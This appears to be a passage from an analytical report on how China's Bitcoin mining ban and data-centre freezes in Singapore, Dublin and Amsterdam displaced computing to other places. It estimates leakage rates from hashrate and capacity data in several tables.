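The same trick distorts the Chinese figures. The pools reported almost no mining in China in July and August, then 30.47 EH/s in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thought many had more likely kept mining secretly behind foreign addresses, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. Switching would have reduced the delay added by a distant connection, which can make a miner lose its reward.

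Converting the shares into EH/s supports this explanation. The May figures below use the network total and the 44% Chinese share from de Vries and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from Cambridge's data.

| Hashrate in EH/s | China | Rest of the world | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2021 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 160.0 |
| August 2021 | 0 | 120.7 | 120.7 |
| September 2021 | 30.5 | 106.2 | 136.7 |
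| January 2022 | 39.6 | 147.9 | 187.5 |

Reported mining outside China fell by 14.5 EH/s between August and September, although an exodus from China should have increased it. The simplest explanation is that at least 14.5 EH/s of the mining reported as foreign in August was actually in China.

The drop to zero was partly real. The whole network's hashrate fell by 45% between May and early July, almost exactly China's share before the ban. False addresses can't explain that fall, because they hide only a machine's location. So nearly all Chinese miners probably stopped for a while, and some then restarted in secret.

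Kazakhstan provides a second check on Cambridge's method. Data from the mining pools put Kazakhstan's share of the world's mining at 18% in August 2021. When the country's internet went down in January 2022, global hashrate fell by 15%. The estimates therefore seem roughly right in ordinary months. They seem least reliable just after a ban, when miners have the most reason to hide.

### Calculating a leakage rate

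A naive leakage rate attributes every change after May 2021 to the ban and divides the growth abroad by the fall in China. By August, reported mining had risen by 31.1 EH/s abroad and fallen by 70.4 in China:

31.1 ÷ 70.4 = 44%

Moving the 14.5 EH/s of apparently disguised mining back to China lowers the rate to 30%. By January 2022 the naive rate was far higher:

(147.9 − 89.6) ÷ (70.4 − 39.6) = 58.3 ÷ 30.8 = 189%

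Taken literally, this means the ban increased mining abroad by almost twice as much as it reduced mining in China. But mining abroad was already growing quickly. American hashrate rose from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 EH/s in June, before many Chinese machines could have arrived.

Bitcoin mining in the United States reached 71 EH/s in January 2022. It would have reached about 41 if it had kept adding the same number of EH/s each month, or about 53 if it had kept growing at the same percentage rate. On these trends, between a third and three-fifths of American growth after June would have happened without the ban.

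The next table applies those fractions to the whole of the growth outside China.

| Growth abroad that would have happened anyway | Growth that the ban caused | Leakage rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3 EH/s | 189% |
| One-third | 38.9 EH/s | 126% |
| Three-fifths | 23.3 EH/s | 76% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

These rates still assume that China's hashrate would have stayed at 70.4 EH/s without the ban. If it would otherwise have grown to 90 EH/s, the ban removed 50.4 EH/s instead of 30.8, and the rate in the third row falls from 76% to 46%.

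Bitcoin's reward system is another reason to doubt the rates above 100%. Miners add machines until the cost of running them equals what they can earn, and the ban didn't increase the total number of new bitcoins. Foreign miners should eventually replace the lost mining about one for one if power abroad costs as much as it did in China, and replace less if it costs more. A long-run leakage rate somewhat below 100% is therefore plausible, but the data are too poor to give a precise figure.

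Mining pool records also can't show how much of the leakage was relocation, because they don't indicate whether a new machine in Texas came from Sichuan or straight from the factory. American miners could have bought new machines that would otherwise have gone to Chinese miners. Some Chinese miners did say they were moving. MClouds announced in May 2021 that it would go to Kazakhstan, and Bideer planned to leave for Europe and North America, according to Caixin. The rapid growth in Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, also looks like relocation.

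### What happened in the host countries

Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts then forced miners to suspend work, and in January 2022 the country's internet was down for a week. The government raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered miners. Kazakhstan's hashrate was down to 24.79 EH/s in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

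Philpot (2026) reports in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that by June 2026 Kazakhstan had only about 15 EH/s and had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. He attributes this to years of electricity rationing, compulsory sales of coins through a state-backed financial center and action against illegal miners. The government has recently changed direction again, with a decree that offers tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining.

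Other host countries have also reconsidered accepting miners. Ethiopia, which attracted miners with cheap hydropower, stopped issuing them new power permits in mid-2025 because its grid was under strain. Its hashrate still rose from 20 EH/s in late 2025 to 27.5 EH/s in early 2026 because, as Philpot explains, miners with existing permits were still finishing their sites. By June it had fallen to about 23 EH/s. Norway also turned against new mining facilities in 2025.

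A large inflow of miners can therefore lead the host country to impose its own restrictions. Miners might eventually run out of places to go, but so far they have found new ones. The United States could absorb far more mining than Kazakhstan, and some states welcomed it, including Kentucky, which offered tax breaks. In January 2022 the United States had 70.97 EH/s of mining power, almost three times as much as Kazakhstan.

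Russia shows how hard it was to predict where mining would settle. It has large energy reserves and a border with China, but its reported hashrate fell from 13.56 EH/s in August 2021 to 8.74 EH/s in January 2022. Cambridge suggested that the hostility of Russia's central bank to mining had deterred miners. Some of the hashrate reported in August could also have come from miners in China using Russian IP addresses. But by 2026 Russia was the second-largest mining country, with about 162 EH/s by Hashrate Index's estimates.

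Bans elsewhere have had mixed results too. Venezuela reaffirmed a nationwide ban in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. An industry writer quoted by Philpot says that the state does most of the mining there and that the crackdown targets private miners who draw power from the residential grid.

### Whether the ban made Bitcoin dirtier

In a 2022 commentary in the journal *Joule*, De Vries and colleagues estimated that Bitcoin became dirtier after the ban, even though mining had used a lot of Chinese coal. They combined Cambridge's location data with the average emissions from electricity generation in each place.

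By one estimate, the carbon intensity of Bitcoin's electricity rose 17%, from an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 558 in August 2021, while the share of renewable electricity fell from 41.6% to 25.1%. Miners had lost access to hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, and many now used electricity from American natural gas or Kazakh coal. Coal power causes more emissions in Kazakhstan than in China because of the type of coal and because Kazakhstan's power plants are less efficient.

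The higher carbon intensity adds roughly 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the August 2021 level of electricity use, about 13.4 GW. A leakage rate measured in hashrate wouldn't capture this increase. Even if the ban had reduced the world's mining by 10%, a 17% rise in carbon intensity would have increased emissions by about 5%, assuming electricity use fell by the same percentage as mining.

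The authors say only that the intensity "may have increased", with good reason. Their figures for August count no mining in China, because the pools reported none. The true increase was smaller if miners were secretly using Sichuan's hydropower during the rainy season, but could have been larger if they were using coal in Xinjiang. When the authors reassigned the doubtful Irish and German mining to other countries, the estimated increase rose to about 20%.

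The study also used average emissions, which can be misleading when a new mine changes which power plants run. New York's electricity is mostly low-carbon, for instance, but miners there have brought disused fossil-fuel plants back into service. A mine powered by one of these plants causes much higher emissions than an estimate based on the state's average would show.

### Underground mining in China

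Chinese mining never stopped for long after the ban. Miners adapted by spreading out, working on a small scale and using off-grid electricity. In November 2021, China's planning agency said it would focus its crackdown on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organizations that mined (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*).

The most recent figures come from Hashrate Index, owned by Luxor, which sells services to miners. Hashrate Index combines pool data with evidence on sales of mining machines and the software they run, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its method differs from Cambridge's, so small differences between their estimates don't mean much.

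| Date | China's share | China's hashrate | World hashrate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | About 1,030 EH/s |
| Q1 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | About 1,066 EH/s |
| Q2 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s | About 1,004 EH/s |
| Q3 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | About 940 EH/s |

The first row comes from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), with the world total calculated from China's share. The drop in early 2026 followed a crackdown in Xinjiang in December 2025, when about 400,000 machines went offline, according to Philpot. ForkLog reports that experts also linked the next quarter's fall to the crackdown.

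China's share then rose slightly even as its hashrate kept falling, because mining shrank faster elsewhere. Philpot attributes the worldwide decline mainly to a fall of about 50% in Bitcoin's price since October 2025, and partly to some mining companies switching their sites to AI. China's ban does not explain this decline.

China has more hashrate than before the ban, about 115 EH/s compared with 70. Its miners may not use more electricity, though, because newer machines make more guesses per unit of energy. At the average efficiency of May 2021, 115 EH/s would need over 9 GW. With machines four times as efficient, it would need about 2.3 GW, less than half of what Chinese miners probably used before the ban.

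Even 2.3 GW is more power than Xinjiang's miners reportedly switched off in June 2021. Mining on that scale seems hard to hide from every power company and local official. Some officials may be tolerating it, or Hashrate Index's estimate may be too high.

### Did the ban fail?

One reading is that China's ban moved mining to other countries. Worldwide mining reached a record within eight months, China was soon the second-largest mining country again, and the electricity used for Bitcoin may have become dirtier. Miners worldwide used about 13 GW in May 2021 and 15.4 GW in March 2023, according to estimates by de Vries and colleagues and by Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023).

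The other reading is that the ban permanently reduced China's share of mining but not the world total. China had 44% of the world's hashrate just before the ban and has about 12% now. Hidden mining farms, which risk losing their power and machines at any time, have replaced large, open ones. This reading fits the figures better, but it probably overstates the ban's role in the long-term decline.

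Between September 2019 and April 2021, China's share fell by 39% of its initial value. If it had kept falling at that rate without a ban, it would have reached about 9% by June 2026, which is lower than its actual share. There's no strong reason to think the trend would have lasted that long, especially if a change in Cambridge's sample exaggerated it. But the comparison shows that today's low share alone doesn't prove the ban had a lasting effect. The evidence for a large immediate effect is much stronger, because the whole network's hashrate collapsed within weeks of the orders.

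The ban's success depends on which of Beijing's aims one considers. It closed the mines that the government blamed for rising coal demand in Xinjiang, at least for a time. It probably also reduced the electricity China uses for mining, unless the underground miners run very old machines. Its effect on financial risk is harder to judge because hashrate doesn't measure how much money Chinese investors have in Bitcoin.

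The ban was much less effective at reducing mining worldwide. It caused a sharp fall, but after about six months miners elsewhere, some using machines from China, had replaced what was lost.

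## Singapore's data-center freeze and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new data centers. Two years later the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, had only 10 megawatts (MW) of working data centers. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 MW, about as much as Singapore by some counts. Analysts often attribute this growth to the freeze. But Singapore let existing sites keep running, so their operators, unlike Chinese Bitcoin miners, did not have to move their machines. Any displacement was mainly of new projects that would otherwise have been built in Singapore.

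### What the freeze stopped

Singapore's government told the industry about the freeze in 2019, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). It stopped releasing State land for data centers and paused new ones on existing State land. Its main concern was the rapid growth of an industry that uses a lot of water and electricity. In five years it had approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of capacity, compared with 12 totaling 307 MW in the previous five years.

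Data centers used 5.3% of Singapore's electricity in 2019 and about 7% in 2020, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *MCI response to PQ on data on total carbon emissions* (2021). Many accounts wrongly give the 7% share as Singapore's reason for the freeze. Data centers' consumption rose by 24% in 2020, from 2.75 to 3.40 terawatt-hours, even though the freeze had already begun.

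The freeze slowed the growth of Singapore's data-center capacity but did not stop it. Official figures put capacity at about 1 gigawatt (GW) in 2021 and 1.4 GW in July 2024. Singapore had made its first awards after the freeze only a year before the later figure, so most of the increase probably came from projects approved earlier or from a count that included more facilities.

### The rationed reopening

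Singapore lifted the freeze in 2022 but invited companies to compete for only a small amount of new capacity. It received more than 20 proposals and, in July 2023, provisionally awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, according to *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) from EDB, Singapore's investment promotion agency. DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, didn't break ground on its site until July 2025, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025).

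In May 2024 the government published a roadmap that promised at least 300 MW more capacity "in the near term", with perhaps another 200 MW for operators that used green energy. On August 21, 2026, it made its next awards, of 50 MW each, to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, again choosing from more than 20 proposals (EDB, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026). The winners must get at least half their power from green sources and build on Jurong Island, an industrial island off the main one. The market research firm DC Byte expects the first data center there in 2029 or 2030, according to Lim's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. The government will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

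According to Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia*, the credit agency Fitch says the 200 MW fell well short of what the bidders wanted and expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor. EDB didn't publish the total they requested. If 20 bidders had each asked for 50 MW, the total would have been 1,000 MW, five times what was on offer.

Singapore has therefore awarded about 280 MW in the four years since it lifted the freeze, or 70 MW a year, compared with about 154 MW a year during the earlier boom. It has restricted new data centers since 2019, although the complete stop lasted only three years.

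### How much Johor has built

The best-known figure for Johor's data-center capacity comes from DC Byte (2024), which put the total at more than 1,500 MW in February 2024. That total included data centers under construction or planned, and most of the capacity didn't exist yet. Lim reported in *Johor's data centre boom* that the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted only 200 MW in operation at the end of 2023.

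Comparing live capacity with a total that includes the pipeline can greatly exaggerate growth. *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025) reports that Johor grew from 10 MW to over 1,500 MW in three years, a 150-fold increase. The 10 MW was live capacity, but the 1,500 MW included the pipeline. Live capacity at the end of 2024 was 397 MW, a 40-fold increase from 10 MW, according to DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025). About 61% of Johor's total was then "early stage", meaning developers hadn't yet secured everything they needed to start building.

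The Indonesian island of Batam, also close to Singapore, has added much less data-center capacity than Johor. DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) puts Batam's live capacity at 8 MW in mid-2025.

| Place and date | Live capacity, MW | Pipeline, MW | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johor, 2021 | 10 | No figure | Lim |
| Johor, end of 2022 | Between 10 and 200 | No figure | Inferred from the rows above and below |
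| Johor, end of 2023 | 200 | Over 1,300 | Lim and DC Byte |
| Johor, end of 2024 | 397 | 3,385 | DC Byte |
| Johor, mid-2025 | 487 | 5,288 | DC Byte |
| Johor, end of 2025 | Over 900 | No figure | Lim |
| Johor, mid-2026 | 1,110 | 3,088 | Business Today |
| Batam, mid-2025 | 8 | 455 | DC Byte |

The pipeline seems to shrink in 2026 only because the last Johor row uses Cushman & Wakefield's figures instead of DC Byte's. Another consultancy, Knight Frank, put the pipeline at 8,542 MW, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Because these estimates differ so much, the pipeline is a poor measure of how much computing has moved.

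Even contracts for electricity overstate what data centers use. In December 2024, 38 Malaysian projects had contracts for up to 5.9 GW but were drawing only 405 MW. Some of that gap is normal for sites still being built, but Malaysia's Energy Commission concluded that some applications were probably speculative (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*).

Knight Frank counts 1,110 MW of live data-center capacity in Johor, almost as much as the 1,118 MW it counts in Singapore. Singapore's government puts the country's capacity higher, at more than 1,400 MW. The gap between the two Singapore figures may be data centers that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run for themselves, since these companies rarely disclose their capacity.

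### Who crossed the strait

Princeton Digital Group, a Singapore-based operator, is the clearest example of a company linking its move to the freeze. Its chief technology officer, Asher Ling, told Lim that both the freeze and the sudden demand for AI had driven its rapid construction in Johor. The company bought land in Johor and Batam in about 2022. It began driving piles in Johor in July 2023, had power by the following March and opened the first 60 MW in July 2024. Its land in Batam was still empty.

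An unnamed operator that bought land in both places during the freeze said it started with Johor because approvals were faster there. Malaysia also offered generous tax exemptions, and in 2023 its electricity utility launched a scheme to cut the wait for a grid connection from more than three years to 12 months. Being close to Singapore wasn't enough on its own, since Batam is also close and grew more slowly.

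Other companies' actions fit the same explanation. Keppel, which has links to Singapore's government, built a 10 MW data center in Johor in 2021, while the freeze was in force. Paul Mah, a technology commentator in Singapore, says GDS and others quickly copied it. Michael Murphy of Linesight, a construction consultancy, said the freeze had led operators to look at places such as Johor and Batam (Publicnow, 2023).

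Some companies that won data-center capacity in Singapore also went to Johor. GDS, Microsoft and ByteDance all had a share in Singapore's 2023 awards, yet GDS still built in Johor, Microsoft bought land there, and ByteDance became one of its largest data-center tenants. Either their awards were too small for them or they had other reasons to go.

### How much of the growth the freeze caused

The best argument that the freeze started Johor's growth is that Johor's other attractions are much older. Its land and electricity were already cheap, and the two governments had promoted the region as a single economic zone since the 1990s. Yet Johor had only 10 MW of data-center capacity in 2021. Something new must have started the growth, and the freeze came at about the right time.

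The timing of Johor's growth also roughly fits the AI boom. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after Singapore had lifted the freeze, and 82% of Johor's live capacity in mid-2026 had opened since the end of 2023. Chinese operators can finish a data center in 9 to 12 months, so most projects that companies built in Johor because of the 2019–22 freeze would have opened by the end of 2023. The 200 MW that Johor had by then is the remaining 18%, and some of it probably had other causes.

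The early projects may also have attracted later ones by giving Johor experienced builders and a reputation. Rangu Salgame, Princeton Digital's chief executive, said in 2025 that the heads of global technology companies wouldn't have heard of Johor three years earlier. If he is right, the freeze sent few of those companies there directly, but it may have helped create the cluster they later joined.

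Some of the new sites would hardly have fit in Singapore under any policy. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), DayOne began clearing land for one AI campus in June 2023, and by October 2026 the campus had 473 MW for computing equipment. That is as much as Singapore approved in three years at its fastest pace. A company that only wanted to train AI models could also have chosen Thailand or Texas, because training doesn't need to be near users.

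Demand from Chinese companies is another, partly separate cause of Johor's growth. These companies were already looking to Southeast Asia after the trade war with the United States began in 2018, and Chinese AI developers now rent chips abroad that they can't easily buy at home. Social media companies accounted for 61% of the capacity taken up in Johor in the first half of 2025, and AI for the rest, according to Knight Frank's figures in W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*. Some of this demand might still have gone to Singapore, since ByteDance competed for capacity there.

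Growth elsewhere suggests that Johor would have expanded even without Singapore's freeze. In the first half of 2025, the data-center pipeline grew by 70% in Malaysia and by 193% in Thailand, though Thailand started from a low base, according to Mingtiandi's *APAC data centre pipeline grew 16% in H1 on AI-driven demand*. Kuala Lumpur has the same taxes and electricity utility as Johor but is much farther from Singapore. Developers had 600 MW under construction around Kuala Lumpur, compared with 1,500 MW in Johor, according to estimates by the property firm JLL in Newpages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). Thailand and Kuala Lumpur may also have received some of Singapore's overflow, so the comparison is imperfect.

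A rough calculation shows how much of Johor's growth the freeze and the rationing together could explain. It assumes that without them Singapore would have kept approving data centers from mid-2019 to mid-2026, either at the slower pace of the first five-year period or at the faster pace of the second. Subtracting the 280 MW it did award gives the capacity it turned away.

| Pace without restrictions | Approvals over seven years | Capacity turned away | Share of Johor's 1,100 MW growth, if all of it went there |
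| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61 MW a year | 430 MW | 150 MW | 14% |
| 154 MW a year | 1,075 MW | 795 MW | 72% |

The second row is probably too high. It assumes that every project went to Johor, when some would have gone elsewhere or never been built, and that Singapore had enough land and power to roughly double its 2021 capacity. On the other hand, the 154 MW average may include the first part of the freeze, so the earlier pace may have been faster. The AI boom would also have brought more applications.

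A fair guess is that Singapore's restrictions caused between 15% and 50% of Johor's growth in live capacity. The three-year freeze alone probably caused less than a fifth directly. If the restrictions removed 795 MW from Singapore and caused half of Johor's growth, the leakage rate would be

550 ÷ 795 = 69%

before counting anything that went to Batam or farther away.

EDB probably has the data to narrow this range. It knows which companies lost in the two rounds, how much capacity they wanted and what for. If the losers then built much more in Johor than similar companies that won or never applied, the difference would be a good measure of displacement. Dated contracts with tenants would help too, especially if they showed who had first tried to rent space in Singapore. So would figures on how much of Johor's computing serves people in Singapore and how much is training that could run anywhere.

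### Malaysia's own limits

Malaysia has begun to restrict data centers for some of the same reasons as Singapore. Data centers now use 7% of Malaysia's electricity, the same share they used in Singapore in 2020, and the Malaysian government expects them to use about a third by 2035, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres guzzle one third Malaysia's electricity 2035*.

On February 24, 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that new data-center applications unrelated to AI "have already been stopped", according to EdgeProp's *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*. Newswav's *Govt halts non-AI data centre approvals over energy, water concerns* reports that the government had begun limiting them one and a half to two years earlier, which would be in 2024. Johor's live capacity has more than doubled since then, probably because projects that already had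 approval could continue.

Anwar said that AI projects bringing advanced technology were still "easily approved". This could change what Johor hosts, since most of its committed capacity was for storage and social media, according to Lim. A company would find it easier to get approval in Malaysia for a frontier training cluster than for a data center that stores videos.

Other rules have made building in Johor more expensive or more complicated. Higher electricity prices in 2025 could raise operating costs by 10–14%, according to Knight Frank. Since early 2026, operators have also had to use at least 85% of the power they declare for their first four years, or pay S$2.74 (Singapore dollars) for each kilowatt they fall short. An operator that declared 100 MW and used 50 MW would be 35 MW short and owe about S$96,000 each time the penalty applied. The penalty should discourage speculative claims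 on the grid, though it is small compared with the cost of a data center.

Authorities have also tightened the criteria for water applications. Data centers used only 0.6% of Johor's water in late 2025, according to W.Media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets*, but the state often has supply interruptions. In February 2026 about 50 people protested at a construction site over dust and the industry's demand for water.

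Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country, according to jssezmonitor's *Malaysia is saying No the wrong types of Data Center*. The rule targets chips that leave Malaysia, so it doesn't stop a company from using them in Johor.

Despite these measures, only 0.7% of the data-center space that operators rent out in Johor was vacant in mid-2026, compared with 4.9% in Singapore. TechRepublic reports that the main limit on growth is now the power grid, which Malaysia would have to expand even without new rules.

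### Why Singapore remained the hub

Singapore kept its existing data centers and the things that had attracted them. Chow, Lai and Liu (2023), in *Interim Report*, interviewed 31 people with a stake in the industry and identified four advantages:

- 25 undersea cables and a reliable electricity grid
- political stability and trusted courts
- little risk of natural disasters
- a concentration of operators and skilled workers

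All the interviewees were frustrated by the freeze, which had raised costs, but they still expected Singapore to remain competitive.

The researchers expected that financial trading and sensitive data would stay in Singapore, while streaming, social media and cryptocurrency mining could leave. For most of the work that stayed, Singapore's laws and its cluster of companies probably mattered more than network delay. People in the industry often use delay to explain the split, but a signal takes only about 0.3 milliseconds to travel the 60 km from the border to one of Johor's main data-center parks.

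Singaporean companies also profit from Johor's growth. Singtel is building a campus there with Malaysia's national telecoms company, and the Singaporean bank OCBC helped arrange DayOne's financing. Singapore can therefore keep headquarters, finance and cable connections while Johor supplies most of the land and electricity.

Singapore's government doesn't seem to have seen this as a failure. In 2023 EDB praised the winning bidders for "linking with offshore DCs to complement Singapore's capacity". That November a minister told Parliament that data centers planned by Princeton Digital, GDS and others in Batam, Indonesia, would create jobs in both countries, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on Nongsa Digital Park* (2023). When an opposition politician asked in 2024 what share of the world's computing power Singapore was aiming for, the government replied that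 it had no target and that its needs would depend partly on "available alternatives", according to the Leader of the Opposition's *Specific Targets for Singapore's Global Share of Aggregate Computing Power* (2024).

The government did want more data centers, however, and began approving them again partly to secure computing for AI. It said it had imposed the freeze to work out how the industry could grow within Singapore's limited resources and climate commitments. A data center in Johor takes no electricity from Singapore's grid, so diverting data centers there served most of that aim. It did less for the climate, because those data centers draw on power plants in Malaysia, whose emissions Singapore's targets don't count.

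## Data-center freezes in Dublin and Amsterdam

Dublin and Amsterdam are two of Europe's five main data-center markets, along with Frankfurt, London and Paris. Amsterdam stopped new data centers for a year in 2019, and from 2021 Ireland's electricity regulator in effect stopped them around Dublin. As in Singapore, existing sites kept running, so any displacement was mainly diversion of new projects. The displaced capacity is much harder to find than Singapore's, which had one obvious neighbor to go to. A company that couldn't build in Amsterdam could choose the next town, the far north of the Netherlands or another country.

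### How a grid rule froze building around Dublin

Ireland's freeze began as a rule on grid connections, which the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) issued in November 2021. Grid operators could offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the local grid was short of capacity, whether the data center would bring its own generation, and whether it could cut its demand when asked.

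The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the criteria were so onerous that they amounted to a de facto moratorium, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. The effect was strongest around Dublin, where the grid was under the most strain. EirGrid, the national grid operator, indicated in early 2022 that it didn't expect to connect more data centers there before 2028.

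Data centers' share of Ireland's electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, according to CRU's *New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres*. Ireland's Central Statistics Office puts the share at 14% in 2021, 18% in 2022 and 22% in 2024. The share grew by half from 2021 to 2023, in the two years after the CRU's direction, probably because companies were filling sites that already had connections. The slower growth in 2024 could mean that the freeze was starting to limit demand, though one year is weak evidence.

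Some companies sought to power their data centers by burning natural gas on site instead of connecting to the electricity grid. The Irish government said in 2022 that such "islanded" data centers were not in line with national policy, but the CRU's direction covered only connections to the electricity grid. A gas-powered site causes no leakage, because the computing stays in Ireland. It puts no load on the grid but adds to the country's emissions.

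On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced its direction with a policy that lets data centers connect if they supply their own power. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the criteria for sites above 10 MVA, or roughly 10 MW. A data center has to provide new generation, on site or nearby, that it can switch on when needed. It also has to add enough renewable generation to cover at least 80% of its annual demand. The grid operator considers the data center's location as well. The policy doesn't apply to factories or other large users.

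These conditions are demanding. A 100 MW data center running constantly would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year and would need about 700 gigawatt-hours of new renewable electricity to meet them. If wind turbines average 30% of their maximum output over a year, supplying this would take about 270 MW of turbines, in addition to the generation that the data center can switch on.

O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, describe the change as replacing a "moratorium style approach" with conditional access. They note that a data center's own generation must take part in the electricity market, so it can help supply the grid, unlike a gas plant that is not connected to the grid. The policy replaces a near-ban with a cost. Some companies will pay it and stay, but others may still find it cheaper to build abroad.

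### Amsterdam's stops and the national limit

On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, suddenly stopped all new data centers. Officials said land was scarce and they wanted more control over where data centers went, according to DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*. The market had been growing by 10–15% a year.

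The municipalities lifted the freeze in 2020 but steered new data centers to designated zones and set strict efficiency standards. Stijn Grove, head of the Dutch Data Center Association, said the industry would in effect face no restraint on its growth, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*. He later told DCD that the freeze had done damage anyway, because trust in a market is "hard to gain but easy to lose".

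Edgar van Essen, who runs the operator Switch Datacenters, said that the two municipalities made up less than 20% of the wider Amsterdam market, but that Americans who saw headlines about Amsterdam being closed would choose another city. If he is right, the freeze also drove away investment it didn't legally cover.

The national government intervened after a dispute over Meta's plan to build the largest data-center campus in the Netherlands, a 200 MW site in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. Meta had planning permission, but the state owned part of the land and the Dutch Senate opposed selling it. Meta abandoned the project in 2022.

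In February 2022 the Dutch government banned new "hyperscale" data centers, defined as those with more than 10 hectares of built floor space and a grid connection of at least 70 MW. It exempted two areas that already had large data centers. CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed* identifies them as part of Het Hogeland, in the northern province of Groningen, and two business sites in North Holland. A lasting rule replaced the temporary ban in January 2024.

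In April 2025, Amsterdam decided to allow no more data centers or expansions of existing ones, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025). The city wanted to keep its scarce land and grid capacity for other purposes.

| Start | Area | What the rule stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | All new data centers, for one year |
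| February 2022 | The Netherlands, except two areas | New sites above both national limits |
| December 2023 | Amsterdam | New data centers outside designated business parks |
| April 2025 | Amsterdam | All new data centers and expansions, until at least 2030 |

### Microsoft's three towers

The largest known exception to these rules is in Amsterdam's port, where the British developer Pure DC is building three 85-meter towers with Microsoft as the only tenant. Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water* reports that the towers would use 807 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the permit application. All of Amsterdam's households used 869 million in 2024.

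Reports in January 2026 described the project as a way around the national ban. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* said it could go ahead because the developer had divided it into three data centers with separate permits. Each tower has a 33 MW connection, below the 70 MW limit, but together they have 99 MW.

But the division probably made no difference to the national ban. The ban applies only to sites above both limits, as the housing minister explains in *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (Kostić, Teunissen and Boekholt-O'Sullivan, 2026), a record of parliamentary questions. Even counted as one data center, the towers have less than 10 hectares of floor space. They cover about 2.3 hectares of ground, according to Swissinfo's *Países Bajos admite no poder frenar un gran centro de datos*. The project also received its building permit in November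 2020, 15 months before the ban began.

The province of North Holland did use the division as an argument, telling its councillors that three separate data centers "do not meet the criteria for a hyperscale", according to DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026). The towers are therefore better evidence that a moratorium exempts earlier projects and a badly drawn definition exempts others than that a company evaded a moratorium. In a leakage calculation, they count as capacity that the freeze never removed from Amsterdam.

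Pieter Grinwis, an opposition member of parliament, proposed applying the ban to any site above either limit. That would cover future towers like these, but it probably couldn't revoke existing permits. In November 2026 another member proposed a broader moratorium that would also cover smaller data centers and several built side by side (Beckerman, 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters*). The government plans to send parliament a new data-center policy early in 2027, according to 1848.nl's *Verzoek tot omwisseling Commissiedebatten Digitale infrastructuur & economie en Digitale Grondrechten* (2026).

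### In the next town

Haarlemmermeer seems the obvious place for data centers that can't be built in Amsterdam. It also took part in the 2019 freeze, but four of the seven very large data centers under construction in the Netherlands in 2026 were there, according to Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands*. All seven already had permits when parliament called for a halt to such projects.

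These four sites don't prove displacement, because Haarlemmermeer already had more than 30 data centers and was attractive for many of the same reasons as Amsterdam. Proving it would require knowing whether the sites' developers had first tried to build in Amsterdam.

Other neighbors also introduced limits. The province of Utrecht banned new data centers in 2021, and Leiden, Breda and Westland have been working on similar measures. In Flevoland, the province that includes Zeewolde, the council voted 30 to 9 not to cooperate with data centers in unsuitable places until it had a strategy, according to DCD's *Dutch province of Flevoland enforces temporary data center moratorium*.

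Even Amsterdam isn't completely closed to new data centers. In August 2026, residents were campaigning against a 24,000-square-meter data center planned for the south of the city (Darroch, 2026, *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre*).

### In the rest of the country

The national rule openly encourages diversion by still allowing very large data centers in the two exempt areas. One is around Middenmeer, about 50 km north of Amsterdam. Microsoft's data center there used 1.17 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than 1% of the country's electricity, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026).

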